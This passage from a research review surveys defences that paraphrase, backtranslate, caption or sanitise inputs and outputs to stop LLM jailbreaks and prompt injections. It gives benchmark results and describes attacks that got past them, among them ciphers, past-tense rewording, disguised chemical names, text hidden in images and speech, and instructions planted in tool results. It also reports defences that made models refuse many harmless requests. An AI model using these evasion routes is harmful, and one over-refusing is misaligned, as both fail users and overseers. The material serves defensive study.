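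On MT-Bench, a set of 80 ordinary prompts, backtranslation lowered the average quality score from 8.71 to 8.60 for GPT-3.5, from 7.36 to 7.26 for Llama 2 and from 6.80 to 6.34 for Vicuna. Paraphrasing lowered Vicuna's score less, to 6.69. Paraphrasing makes many answers slightly worse, whereas backtranslation leaves most answers intact and replaces a few with refusals. If the judge gave each wrongful refusal the minimum score of 1, Vicuna's drop under backtranslation would correspond to refusing about 8% of prompts.

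Some of these refusals may occur because the system detects refusals crudely, by searching the answer for strings such as "illegal" and "OpenAI". The system could therefore reject a good answer to a question about tenancy law at the first step.

The defence needs up to three model calls instead of one: to answer the prompt, infer a request from that answer, and answer the inferred request. On Vicuna, this raised the average time for an ordinary prompt from 42 to 87 seconds. Stopping the third call after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to reveal a refusal, cut the time to 50 seconds and raised GCG's success rate only from 2% to 4%. B can be a small, cheap model, since three different choices of B gave similar results. However, the system cannot display the answer as the target generates it, because the whole check has to finish first.

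### The attacker's indirect control

The attacker writes S, but B receives only O, so S′ can carry no more information about S than O does. Formally, I(S; S′) ≤ I(S; O), where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A suffix that an attacker optimised to act on the target reaches B only if the target copies it into the answer.

The attacker still has indirect control over what B reads, though, because a jailbroken model follows instructions about the form of its answer as well as its content. The attacker can request a particular framing, vocabulary or opening, or even text intended for B. A single prompt then has to produce a useful harmful answer from which B infers a request that the target will accept. This is harder than jailbreaking the target alone, but PAIR's 44% success rate on Vicuna suggests that it is feasible when the target is weak.

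### Asking for a copy

Zhang, Zhang and Foerster (2024), in *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?*, do without both the second model and the inferred request. Their system, PARDEN, gives the target its own answer, a few harmless examples and an instruction to repeat the answer safely. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests should also refuse to copy out a harmful answer. (Some defences for agents repeat the user's trusted request after each tool result, but that is a different idea and translates nothing.)

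Zhang, Zhang and Foerster give two reasons for asking the model to repeat its answer instead of asking whether the answer is harmful. First, models generate text one token at a time, and once an answer has opened with agreement, the most likely continuation is more agreement. A model asked to repeat an answer receives the whole answer as input before it generates anything. Second, they argue that safety training teaches models to refuse rather than to classify. In one test, Claude 2.1 replied that it lacked the context to judge a text threatening mass murder, but it refused to repeat the same text.

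PARDEN compares the copy with the original using BLEU, a measure of word overlap that researchers developed to score machine translations:

BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the copy that occur in the original, wₙ is the weight given to sequences of that length, and BP is a penalty for copies that are too short. PARDEN blocks the answer if the score is below a threshold t.

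A simplified version that counts only single words and adjacent pairs, with equal weights, shows how this works. Suppose an answer about gardening contains "Water the young plants twice a day in summer", and the model's copy has "each" instead of "a". Eight of the nine words match, as do six of the eight pairs, so the score is √(8/9 × 6/8), or about 0.82. Now suppose a burglary plan contains "Wait until the guard leaves the building at night", and instead of copying it, the model replies "I cannot help anyone break into the building, sorry". Only two words and one pair match, so the score is √(2/9 × 1/8), or about 0.17. With t = 0.7, only the gardening advice passes.

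On Llama-2-7B, harmless answers averaged 0.946 and harmful ones 0.435. Scores for refusals vary a lot (two examples in the paper scored 0.49 and 0.045), so a defender has to choose the threshold t using real data. A lower t blocks fewer harmless answers but also fewer harmful ones.

When set to block 90% of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B, PARDEN also blocked 2.0% of harmless ones. Asking the model to classify its answers blocked 24.8% of harmless ones at the same detection rate. On offensive statements from Claude 2.1, PARDEN caught 90.0% with a false positive rate of 1.1%, while classification caught 69.2% with a false positive rate of 2.7%. But few of the harmful answers came from realistic attacks. The published attack produced only 60 jailbreaks from 520 requests, so Zhang, Zhang and Foerster obtained others by writing the first words of the model's answer themselves. Their test therefore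 measures PARDEN's ability to detect harmful text more than its resistance to attackers.

A false positive rate of 2% also means that most blocked answers are harmless when harmful answers are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, then among 100,000 answers PARDEN would block 90 harmful ones and about 2,000 harmless ones. For comparison, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of trained classifiers at Anthropic that flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 50 answers in 100,000. That system had a narrower task, because it checked only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

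PARDEN takes little compute because the model reads the whole answer but needs to copy only about the first 60 tokens. Detection quality, measured as the chance that a random harmful answer scores below a random harmless one, rose from 0.944 with five tokens to 0.960 with 60. It was slightly lower with the full answer, at 0.955, because copying errors accumulate in long texts.

### Later tests

*TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) independently tested backtranslation against 19 attacks on Vicuna-7B. The attacks' average success rate was 51% with no defence, 27% with paraphrasing and 18% with backtranslation. GCG succeeded 32% of the time against paraphrasing and 10% against backtranslation. PAIR succeeded 26% of the time against backtranslation, compared with 6% in the original paper's non-adaptive test.

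Comparisons between papers are unreliable, however, because the measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. Chen and colleagues scored PAIR's results on undefended Vicuna with 19 judges, and the success rate ranged from 2% to 98%. The advantage over paraphrasing is better evidence than any individual rate.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *AISafetyLab*, tested neither method but compared paraphrasing with another output check, in which Vicuna-7B evaluates its own answers. AutoDAN attacks succeeded 46% of the time against paraphrasing and never against the self-check. That fits the argument for working from outputs, but in Wang and colleagues' tests, a self-rating defence let through 88% of AutoDAN attacks. They had set it to block only answers with the maximum harmfulness rating, because Vicuna rated most ordinary material as unethical or illegal. A self-check can block every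 attack if it is set strictly enough to block many legitimate answers too.

None of these three broad benchmarks, by Chen, Shen, and Zhang and Lei with their colleagues, includes PARDEN, and its inventors tested no attack designed to defeat it. Backtranslation has had few adaptive tests besides the one using PAIR. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives one reason why such tests are rare. An attacker cannot compute gradients through a defence that isn't differentiable, so only black-box methods such as PAIR can adapt to it. Wang and colleagues also left out adaptive versions of GCG and AutoDAN, which need an output probability that is hard to define for a system with several stages. These obstacles make automated attacks less convenient, but they don't affect human attackers, who don't need gradients.

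### When the harm is no longer recognisable

Both defences assume that the target will recognise harm once the attacker's wording is gone, which fails for a model without safety training. Mistral-7B, for example, produced harmful content whenever asked. When it served as the repeater in PARDEN, in four of five tests the defence could catch 90% of harmful answers only by blocking every harmless one as well.

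Some gaps in a model's safety training can also survive backtranslation. In tests by Chen and colleagues, requests in the past tense succeeded against Vicuna-7B 54% of the time with no defence and 50% with backtranslation. This is probably because the model answers such a request with a historical account, B infers a question about history from it, and the target accepts that question too. The best of the other 28 defences in the benchmark still let through 35% of these requests.

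Encoded answers pose a different problem, because the harm is present but B may be unable to read it. Wang and colleagues name ciphers as a limitation. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a cipher attack succeeded 3% of the time against backtranslation, but it had succeeded only 17% of the time on undefended Vicuna-7B. The same attack worked 61% of the time on GPT-5, perhaps because a more capable model is better at using ciphers. PARDEN might block some encoded answers by accident, since Zhang, Zhang and Foerster found that models copy gibberish poorly. That protection would shrink as models got better at copying, and the same weakness could cause false alarms on legitimate strings of random characters.

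B could learn to decode a standard encoding, but decoding is harder when the key is in the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who had a model replace the names of sensitive chemicals with innocent words, so that the answer looked harmless to anyone who had not seen the prompt. Human attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to Anthropic's earlier system, which checked prompts and answers separately, and 2 in 226,000 queries to a newer system that read each answer together with its prompt. The newer system's rate was about half that of the earlier one, but the counts are small and the newer system also used a larger model to check answers.

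These results weaken the case for looking at outputs alone. Hiding the prompt from B keeps the attacker's text away from it, but also removes information B may need to understand the answer. Showing B the prompt would restore that information, but would also let the attacker influence B directly.

Disguising answers does make them less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions under two attacks that split up the request and obscured the answer. Accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The large difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

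Some answers look harmless in isolation. PARDEN missed a fake product review because nothing in the text distinguished it from a real one. Only 4 of 520 examples were of this kind. Zhang, Zhang and Foerster point out that a user could get the same text by claiming to be a satisfied customer. Checking the prompt as well would raise the false positive rate from b to 2b − b², or from 2% to about 4%, and they judged that increase too large for so few cases. An attacker can also split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. Morpheus, which works over several turns of conversation, was the second most successful attack against backtranslation in Chen and colleagues' tests, with a 40% success rate.

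Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, provide indirect evidence on how often an answer contains too little information to infer the request. They judge whether a jailbreak succeeded by inferring the request from the answer, and count a success only if the inferred request matches the original better than similar decoys do. Their method rarely mistakes a refusal for a success, but it misses many real successes because the answer reveals too little of the request. A defence has an easier task, since the inferred request only has to be one that the target refuses, as in the charity example. Their miss rate therefore probably overstates the problem for backtranslation, but B has the same limited information to work from.

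Neither method helps much against prompt injection. If a planted instruction makes an assistant transfer money to a stranger, the output is an ordinary payment order. The model that infers the prompt would produce a request to make a payment, and the target model would have no reason to refuse that request or to avoid repeating the order. The transfer is harmful because the user never asked for it, which neither defence checks.

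## Turning images and sound into text

Images and recordings give an attacker finer control than text does. An attacker has to swap whole tokens to change a text prompt, but can raise or lower the numeric values of pixels and sound samples by tiny amounts. With white-box access, the attacker can also compute a gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each value to make the desired output more likely. The attacker changes every value slightly, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the attack works.

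The changes can be very small. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, altered 100 recordings so that a speech recogniser transcribed each one as a phrase they had chosen. The largest change to any sample in each recording averaged 81 on a scale that runs to 32,768.

If the target model receives only a caption or transcript, it never processes those numbers, although a perturbation can still affect the captioner or speech recogniser. How much protection this adds depends on the attacker's access. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) altered images to try to make commercial models call a tool of the attacker's choosing. Two methods that compute perturbations on other models never succeeded against GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a third succeeded at most 10% of the time. A line of legible text at the top of the image, refined through repeated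 queries, succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5.5 and Claude and 85% on Gemini. Legible text in an image is therefore a bigger threat than hidden perturbations to models whose parameters are secret.

### Answering again without the image

Harmless images can also weaken a model's refusals. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, gave 1,110 harmful requests to five open vision-language models, which accept both images and text. Each request came with a harmless image that the model did not need to see to answer. Four of the models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time, whereas all five did so nearly 100% of the time without the images. Gou and colleagues suggest that image features shift the model's internal representations away from those that its safety training covered.

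The models could still recognise harmful answers after writing them. Two of the five correctly classified more than 95% of 1,000 answers as safe or unsafe, and accuracy was similar with and without the image. The defence, ECSO, relies on this ability:

1. The model answers the user's question about the image.
2. It judges whether its own answer is harmful. If not, the user gets that answer.
3. Otherwise, the model writes a caption of the image, with the user's question in view so that it includes the relevant details.
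4. The model answers the question again from the caption, without the image and with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

The main tests used MM-SafetyBench, a set of jailbreaks that put the harmful part of a request in an image and keep the typed question innocent. The table gives the share of harmless answers from the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged over eight categories of harm. (The paper prints lower starting averages for the last two rows, but they do not match its own category figures or stated gains.)

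| Content of the image | No defence | ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| Generated picture of the harmful subject | 85.0% | 95.4% |
| Harmful phrase in writing | 48.1% | 90.3% |
| Picture and writing | 48.8% | 86.4% |

Removing the image explains only part of the improvement. When Gou and colleagues typed the harmful requests as plain text, with no image and no defence, 81.9% of answers were harmless, which is lower than any of the ECSO results. They attribute the difference to the instruction in step 4.

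Results on the set of 1,110 requests are stronger evidence that other parts of ECSO matter. ECSO raised LLaVA's rate of harmless answers on this set by 71.3 points, to 91.8%. The rate was still 85.6% when the model could see both the image and the caption in step 4, so most of the gain must have come from checking the first answer and asking again. The image mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, as one would expect when the harmful content is in the image.

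ECSO hardly changed benchmark scores on ordinary questions because it rarely captioned the image. Its self-check wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.6% of harmless exchanges, depending on the model and test. Including the user's question in step 3 also helped. In one example, a caption written for a question about two elephants gave their positions, while a generic caption omitted the positions and led to a wrong answer.

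Developers can also use ECSO to produce training data. Gou and colleagues trained one copy of LLaVA on answers generated by ECSO and another on answers checked by people. The copy trained on ECSO's answers was safer, so a developer might get some of ECSO's benefit without running extra steps on every request.

### Combining captions with text recognition

ECSO depends on the target model to detect its own harmful answers. Wang, Fok and Thing (2025), in *DefenSee*, use separate tools to examine the image instead. One tool produces a heatmap that divides the image into regions the model attends to strongly and regions it mostly ignores, where an attacker might hide something. A second tool cuts out the foreground, and a third extracts any text. GPT-4o then describes the processed images. The target model receives these descriptions, the extracted text and the user's question in a prompt that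 gives it the role of a security auditor, with instructions to refuse if the request could lead to harm and to answer otherwise.

DefenSee is gated too. It runs only if a request closely resembles one of a small set of known attacks or differs enough from a set of known harmless requests.

The following results are averages across the three kinds of image in MM-SafetyBench, this time covering all 13 categories of harm. False refusals are counted on 218 ordinary questions about images. AdaShield-A is a simpler defence that adds a warning to the prompt and does not process the image.

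| Defence | Attack success, MiniGPT-4 | Attack success, LLaVA | False refusals, MiniGPT-4 | False refusals, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| ECSO | 43.0% | 35.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| AdaShield-A | 8.1% | 0.2% | 13.1% | 28.2% |
| DefenSee | 1.4% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 13.8% |

ECSO did far worse here than in the original paper, perhaps because these models were worse at judging their own answers. The scoring may also have counted against ECSO, which asks the model for a harmless answer, not necessarily a refusal. Half of the score came from a search for refusal phrases, which counted any answer without one as a successful attack.

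DefenSee blocked the most attacks, but the results give little evidence that translation was the reason. A warning alone stopped nearly all the attacks on LLaVA, though it caused twice as many false refusals. Removing any one of the three image tools raised attack success on MiniGPT-4 only from 1.8% to between 1.9% and 2.3%. Wang, Fok and Thing also left pixel perturbations to future work, so the tests do not measure how well captioning removes attacks that depend on the input's form.

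DefenSee took 6.7 seconds per request, compared with 5.2 without a defence and more than 15 with ECSO. DefenSee relies on GPT-4o, a much stronger model than either of the small models it protected.

### When the image contains instructions

Accurate text recognition helps against jailbreaks like those in MM-SafetyBench because the harmful phrase reaches the target model as text, and the model has learned to refuse such phrases in text. But a prompt injection may contain nothing the model would refuse, and accurate recognition copies it into the text the model receives.

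Text recognition could make an injection in an image more effective by converting it into text. As the first section described, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues found that models are less likely to follow instructions in images than the same instructions in text. When they planted fixed injections in the material that an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro read, 83% succeeded as text and 42% as images. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, training to follow instructions raised the success rate of text injections from 2% to 69%, but that of image injections only from 0% to 5%. They did not directly test whether text recognition removes this protection.

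They point out that refusing harmful requests and following instructions are separate behaviours, and that both are weaker for images than for text. Converting an image to text may therefore make a model more likely to refuse a jailbreak, but also more likely to follow a planted instruction.

Images do not always weaken an injection, however. Chen, Tsai and colleagues attacked a simulated chat assistant whose instructions warned it not to trust incoming messages. Text injections never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded 32% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sending an optimised image along with the text raised the success rate to 90% against GPT-5.5 and 100% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A defender who transcribed the image would keep the image itself from the model, but the transcribed words would still get through, and the experiment does not show whether they would work as text.

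*QuISE* (2026) counters misleading text in images by keeping the image but replacing the suspicious writing with words unrelated to the picture or the user's question. It makes two versions with different replacement words and chooses an answer by consensus. This keeps the attacker's words from reaching the model, but the system has to identify which writing is suspicious. That is harder with a scanned letter or a chart, where the user needs the model to read the text.

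### An unrelated image that made ECSO work

Zhang, Guan and colleagues separated ECSO's safety check from the translation of the image in a 2026 experiment, reported in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*. They used jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request as a program to complete or a problem in formal logic. The disguised request was always in the text, which they sent either alone or with a decoy, a white image with a typed sentence describing a mountain landscape.

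They tested five commercial models, using 100 harmful requests for each combination of model, attack, defence and condition. The encoded text was identical with and without the decoy. These are the attack success rates with ECSO switched on.

| Model | Program, text only | Program, with decoy | Logic, text only | Logic, with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 32% | 67% | 27% |
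| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 21% | 55% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83% | 10% | 59% | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 4% | 62% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 0% | 56% | 41% |

ECSO had almost no effect on text alone. The program attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded 83% of the time with or without it. When the decoy was attached, ECSO cut this to 10%. Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one for the program attack on Claude, where Anthropic's own filter had already blocked most of the requests.

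The encoded text still reached the model unchanged, so the decoy image could not have destroyed any part of the attack. Without ECSO, attaching the image changed attack success by between −9 and +1 points. The difference with ECSO arose because this implementation has the model check its answer only when the prompt includes an image, whether or not the image is relevant. If the model judges its answer harmful, it writes a caption and answers again.

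The paper gives the example of a request for instructions on making a pickup truck emit black smoke. When the request was written as a program and sent without an image, Gemini 2.0 Flash completed the program with the instructions. When the decoy image was included, the model judged that answer harmful, captioned the mountain sentence and then refused to answer the question. The caption served only as a reason to run the second check.

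Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **Image content.** A blank white image worked almost as well as the mountain sentence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, turning on ECSO cut the success of the program attack from 84% to 14% with the blank image and from 81% to 12% with a natural photograph.
- **Hidden filters.** The effect also appeared on three open models that the experimenters ran themselves without any outside moderation. It was large on two of them, at 22 to 46 points, and small on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 7 to 13 points.
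- **Symbols and code.** On the same open models, the decoy also reduced the success of an attack that disguises requests in ordinary language, by 14 to 20 points.

The researchers present their explanation as a hypothesis because they cannot inspect the commercial models' internal systems. But their own version of ECSO includes the step that depends on an image, so there is little doubt about that part of the mechanism.

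The worked example suggests that ECSO might do less well in practice, because its later steps include the original harmful request in plain English instead of the encoded version. The experimenters had the plain request because they had encoded it themselves, but a deployed system would receive only the encoded text. Its model could still recognise a harmful answer, but would then have to answer the encoded request again. Some of the example is reconstructed from templates, but if the experiments worked this way, the results probably overstate the protection.

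### The cost of the decoy and an attempt to avoid it

Attaching an image to every prompt made the models refuse many harmless requests. Without ECSO, refusals rose from 3% to 62% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 22% to 79% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 4% to 20% on GPT-4o mini. Turning on ECSO changed the refusal rate by at most 7 points on any of the five models, so most of the increase came from the image. The blank image raised refusals less on Gemini 2.0 Flash, to 62%.

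Zhang, Guan and colleagues then tried gating, in which a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, decided whether each prompt looked encoded, and the system attached the decoy only if it did. They tested three models with ECSO switched on. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which refused by far the most harmless requests when the decoy was attached to every prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 29% and GPT-4o mini refused 14%.

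| Measure | No decoy | Decoy when flagged | Decoy always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of program attack | 89% | 10% | 10% |
| Success of logic attack | 49% | 42% | 13% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 11% | 11% | 77% |

The detector flagged nearly all the programs but only 12% to 16% of the logic problems, and at most 1% of harmless requests. Gating therefore removed the drawback, but also most of the protection against the logic problems. The decoy seems unnecessary in this design, since the system could send flagged prompts directly to the second check.

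The adaptive test covered only GPT-4o mini, with 50 requests per attack. ECSO and the decoy had cut the success of the program attack from 78% to 6%. When the attacker replaced the decoy with an image intended to influence the caption, success rose to 24% (12 requests), though most of these answers were program outlines with little harmful content. Success was 8% when the attacker instead added an opening designed to make the answer look harmless. It was 2% with both changes, because the combined prompt looked suspicious and the model usually refused it. For the logic attack, success was 10% before these changes and at most 12% after them.

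One obvious adaptation is missing. The attacker could put the encoded request in the image to avoid checks that examine only text. In a separate test on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a safety prompt called SAGE cut the success rate of requests disguised as set theory from 54% to 4% when they were sent as text. When the same requests were sent as images, 34% succeeded without SAGE and 33% with it.

The exact percentages also depend on which judge scores the answers. The decoy made ECSO more effective under each of four language-model judges, but the success rates based on their scores differed by a factor of two to four for the same answers to the program attack.

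### Transcribing speech

Some voice assistants use a cascade, in which a speech recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper writes a transcript and a language model works from it. Others use an end-to-end audio model, which passes an encoded form of the sound directly to the language model. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a cascade discards acoustic information, whereas an end-to-end model reasons over it. The paper describes backdoors triggered by who is speaking. Such a trigger cannot reach a language model through a transcript that contains only the words.

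Acoustic information seems to help jailbreaks too. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested 100 harmful requests on ten open audio models. The requests succeeded 7.1% of the time when spoken plainly. The most successful attack raised this to 45.8%. It tried many spoken versions of each request, varying the accent, emotion, age, gender, speed and language, and a request counted as a success if any version worked. Placing the requests in a story gave a success rate of 37.6%, and altering the recording, such as by changing its pitch, adding noise or compressing it, gave 22.3%.

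A cascade should remove the parts of these attacks that rely on tone of voice or sound quality, unless they cause transcription errors. A story or a change of language would survive. Feng and colleagues did not test transcription, but they did test an input guard called VoiceShield. It lowered the success rate of the story attack to 16.2%, but the voice attack still succeeded 44.1% of the time, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.1% to 30.7%. A defensive system prompt cut the success rate of both attacks to below 10%, but the models then refused 46.1% of harmless requests.

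*Now You Hear Me* (2026) compares the same jailbreak method in text and in speech, which helps to estimate what transcription could achieve. On GPT-4o Realtime, the attack's success rate on one set of requests was 44.4% as text and 57.9% as speech. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, it was 73% and 86% on another set. Qwen2.5-Omni was slightly more vulnerable to the text version. If a perfect transcript worked only as well as the text version, transcription would remove the advantage of speech on the first two models, but a large share of attacks would still succeed.

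Another attack plays a harmful request quietly underneath harmless speech. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Mitigation with SALMONN-Guard* (2025) found that the attack worked better when the hidden speech was faster and quieter and overlapped for longer. Transcribing the audio would help the defender as long as the target model received only the transcript, which would either omit the hidden request or include it as text that a safety filter could check.

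Transcription can hide useful evidence as well as attacks. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) argues that transcribing speech and then moderating the text adds delay and misses cues in the audio. It proposes a model that transcribes speech and classifies it as malicious or harmless at the same time. But for ordinary tasks that depend only on the words, a cascade (transcription followed by a language model) need not perform worse than an end-to-end model. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared two end-to-end models with cascades built on the same language models. One of them, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its cascade, and the cascades did better in background noise.

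### Altering the audio before transcription

A cascade still has to run a speech recogniser on the attacker's recording, so earlier work tried to protect the recogniser. Hussain and colleagues' WaveGuard transcribes each recording twice, once as received and once after a lossy transformation. It flags the recording if the transcripts differ too much:

d(C(x), C(g(x))) > t

Here x is the recording, g is the transformation, C is the speech recogniser and t is a threshold. The distance d is the number of character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer transcript.

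In one example, an attacker altered a recording of "this is no place for you" so that the recogniser wrote "hey google". After four of the five transformations, the recogniser wrote the original sentence again. Transcripts of ordinary recordings changed much less. With a more robust attack, however, the transcript after transformation was often nonsense, so WaveGuard uses the transformations to detect attacks rather than to repair recordings.

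When attacks were not designed to evade the defence, all five transformations correctly classified 95% to 100% of targeted attacks and harmless recordings. Accuracy was lower, at 83% to 92%, against a single perturbation designed to disrupt the transcription of any recording.

Hussain and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the recogniser and the transformation. The attacker looked for a perturbation that produced the chosen phrase both before and after the transformation. Detection was no better than guessing, whether the defence reduced the precision of the samples, lowered the sampling rate or filtered frequencies.

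Two transformations based on speech and hearing were harder to defeat. One converts the recording to a Mel spectrogram, which shows how loud each frequency band is over time, with the bands spaced roughly as people hear pitch, and then reconstructs the sound from it. The other, linear predictive coding, describes the sound with a simple model of the vocal tract and synthesises it again. With changes of up to 500 on the 32,768-point scale, detection accuracy was still 95.5% and 86.0% respectively. To defeat these transformations completely, the attacker needed changes of more than 2,000, which were clearly audible and over 25 times as large as those needed without a defence.

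The attacker had to preserve the perturbation in a representation designed to keep speech and discard most other detail. It is better to choose a translator by what it keeps and discards than by how much it changes the input. This does not guarantee protection for newer audio models, which can produce a much wider range of outputs. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) tested MP3 compression and two other kinds of audio processing against a jailbreak of end-to-end models. The processing reduced the jailbreak's success rate, but it still worked more than 20% of the time.

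An accurate transcript can still contain an attack. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tested the reverse conversion, turning documents with planted instructions into speech. On GPT-Audio-Mini, 27.3% of the attacks succeeded as text but only 1.3% as speech. On Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the figures were 50.5% and 15.8%. Transcribing a recording may therefore make a model more likely to follow instructions spoken in it. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends labelling transcribed text with its origin and keeping that label through later processing. By default, a system should only describe the recording's content, and it should ask the user for separate confirmation, such as a typed reply, before any action with serious consequences.

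## Rewriting the documents and tool results that agents read

An AI agent reads the user's request, then repeatedly calls a tool, such as an email search or a web browser, and uses the result to decide what to do next. The user writes only the request, and strangers may have written much of what the tools return. *INFUSE* tests agents that work through a computer's command line, with instructions planted in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and command output.

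A model placed between the tools and the agent can rewrite each tool result, so that the agent sees only the rewritten version. A faithful rewrite would keep any instructions an attacker has planted, so developers tell the rewriter to keep information and drop instructions. The rewriter then has to recognise instructions, which brings back part of the detection problem that translation was supposed to avoid.

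In a prompt injection, the user is honest, so a model that rewrites tool results can check whether each passage is relevant to the user's request. A paraphraser that defends against jailbreaks can't rely on the request this way, because the user may be the attacker.

### How much of the text to rewrite

The most thorough design regenerates every tool result in full. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested such a system, which they call a firewall. Its rewriter, the sanitiser, removes instructions unrelated to the user's task and reproduces everything else. It therefore lets through anything that looks relevant, such as an account number that an attacker has changed on a bill the user wants paid. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the sanitiser's few failures on a benchmark called InjecAgent to ambiguous cases. In one such case, the user asks the agent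 to read out an email, and the planted text asks the agent to give an emergency vehicle priority at certain junctions.

A second design deletes suspicious passages and leaves the other words unchanged. In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model (279 million parameters) to identify the tokens that are part of an instruction to an AI system, and their system deletes those tokens. The model can only label text and cannot follow instructions, so an attacker cannot simply order it to leave a passage alone.

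CommandSans removes all instructions addressed to an AI and keeps those addressed to people, without considering the user's task or judging whether an instruction is malicious. In one training example, an email contains a request for its human recipient to make a payment to the sender's bank account and, further down, an order for the recipient's email assistant to forward bank statements. Only the order to the assistant is to be deleted. This keeps ordinary correspondence readable, but an assistant with permission to deal with the user's mail might also act on the payment request.

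*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deliberately triggers the attack to find which passages to delete. It gives the text to an open model, tells the model to follow any instructions in the text, and has it generate a single token. It then deletes runs of neighbouring tokens with high attention weights, which measure how strongly each input token influenced that output. Attackers face a dilemma because an instruction that compels a model more strongly is also easier to find. Geng and colleagues report attack success close to zero, including for attacks adapted to the defence, and a delay of about 1.8 seconds for a text of several thousand tokens.

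However, the dilemma depends on the two models reacting alike. The sanitising model can be as small as Llama-3.1-8B, while the model it protects may be far more capable. The weaker model might barely react to an instruction that only the stronger one can interpret. False information that contains no instruction should also get through.

CausalArmor, a third kind of system, rewrites text only when the agent is about to take a suspicious action, and then only the passages that caused it. Most legitimate text therefore reaches the agent unaltered. But the system doesn't intervene when a planted sentence distorts a summary without causing a suspicious action.

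Unlike extraction into fixed fields, these designs all pass free text to the agent, so each depends on a model to identify which words are safe.

### The firewall sanitiser

The system that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested has two parts. Before a tool call, a minimiser removes private details that the tool does not need. After the call, a sanitiser receives the user's request and the tool result. It is instructed to remove any prompt injection that asks for something unrelated to the request, keep personal information, and return the rest in its original format. It also briefly explains what it removed and records whether the original was safe.

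They tested both parts on *AgentDojo* with GPT-4o as the agent. The attack is written to look like an important message from the user that must be dealt with before the original task. The table also includes a detector and the repeat-the-request defence, which adds a copy of the user's request after each tool result and changes nothing else.

| Defence | Attack success | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
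|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Injection detector | 8.0% | 41.5% | 21.1% |
| Repeating the request | 27.8% | 85.5% | 67.3% |
| Minimiser | 18.2% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Sanitiser | 0.0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| Minimiser and sanitiser | 0.0% | 58.4% | 58.6% |

The sanitiser stopped every attack on its own. Adding the minimiser only reduced utility, partly because it sometimes invented material. In one travel task, the agent asked a tool for the prices of four hotels, and the minimiser replaced the hotels with famous ones such as the Ritz and the Savoy.

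The sanitiser's effect on benign utility is less certain than it appears in the table. The paper's more detailed results give 67.7% instead of 74.1%, so the loss is between 9 and 15 percentage points. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that the agent failed more often with the sanitiser. They attributed the failures in two tasks to the sanitiser removing necessary information, and those in the other seven to the agent's own mistakes. But chance mistakes should be about as common without the sanitiser, so they cannot easily explain a drop in the average. The agent may have found some of the rewritten results harder to use.

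The two cases of lost information also seem inconsistent with the paper's claim that the sanitiser had no false positives. A rewriter can apparently classify a result correctly and still leave out something the agent needs.

Results on two other benchmarks were mixed. The researchers added attempts to steal data to τ-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations. The sanitiser cut attack success from 56.1% to zero, and benign utility unexpectedly rose from 51.7% to 59.1%. Repeating the request hardly helped, leaving attack success at 52.7%. On Agent Security Bench, which covers areas such as finance and online shopping, the sanitiser cut attack success from 67.5% to 16.3% but also lowered benign utility from 72.8% to 64.3%. Repeating the request again had almost no effect on attacks.

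The sanitiser is slow because it rewrites every tool result. Running the *AgentDojo* tasks without attacks took 511 seconds with no defence and 1,697 seconds with the sanitiser, or 3.3 times as long. Runs with attacks took 3.5 times as long. Average output tokens per task rose from 303 to 1,675. Input tokens fell from 3,764 to 2,036, which is surprising because two models read each result. The sanitiser was still faster than CaMeL, a defence that runs the agent's plan in a restricted interpreter. On the banking and Slack tasks, runs with attacks took 3,348 seconds with the sanitiser and 8,417 with CaMeL.

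### What a score of zero means

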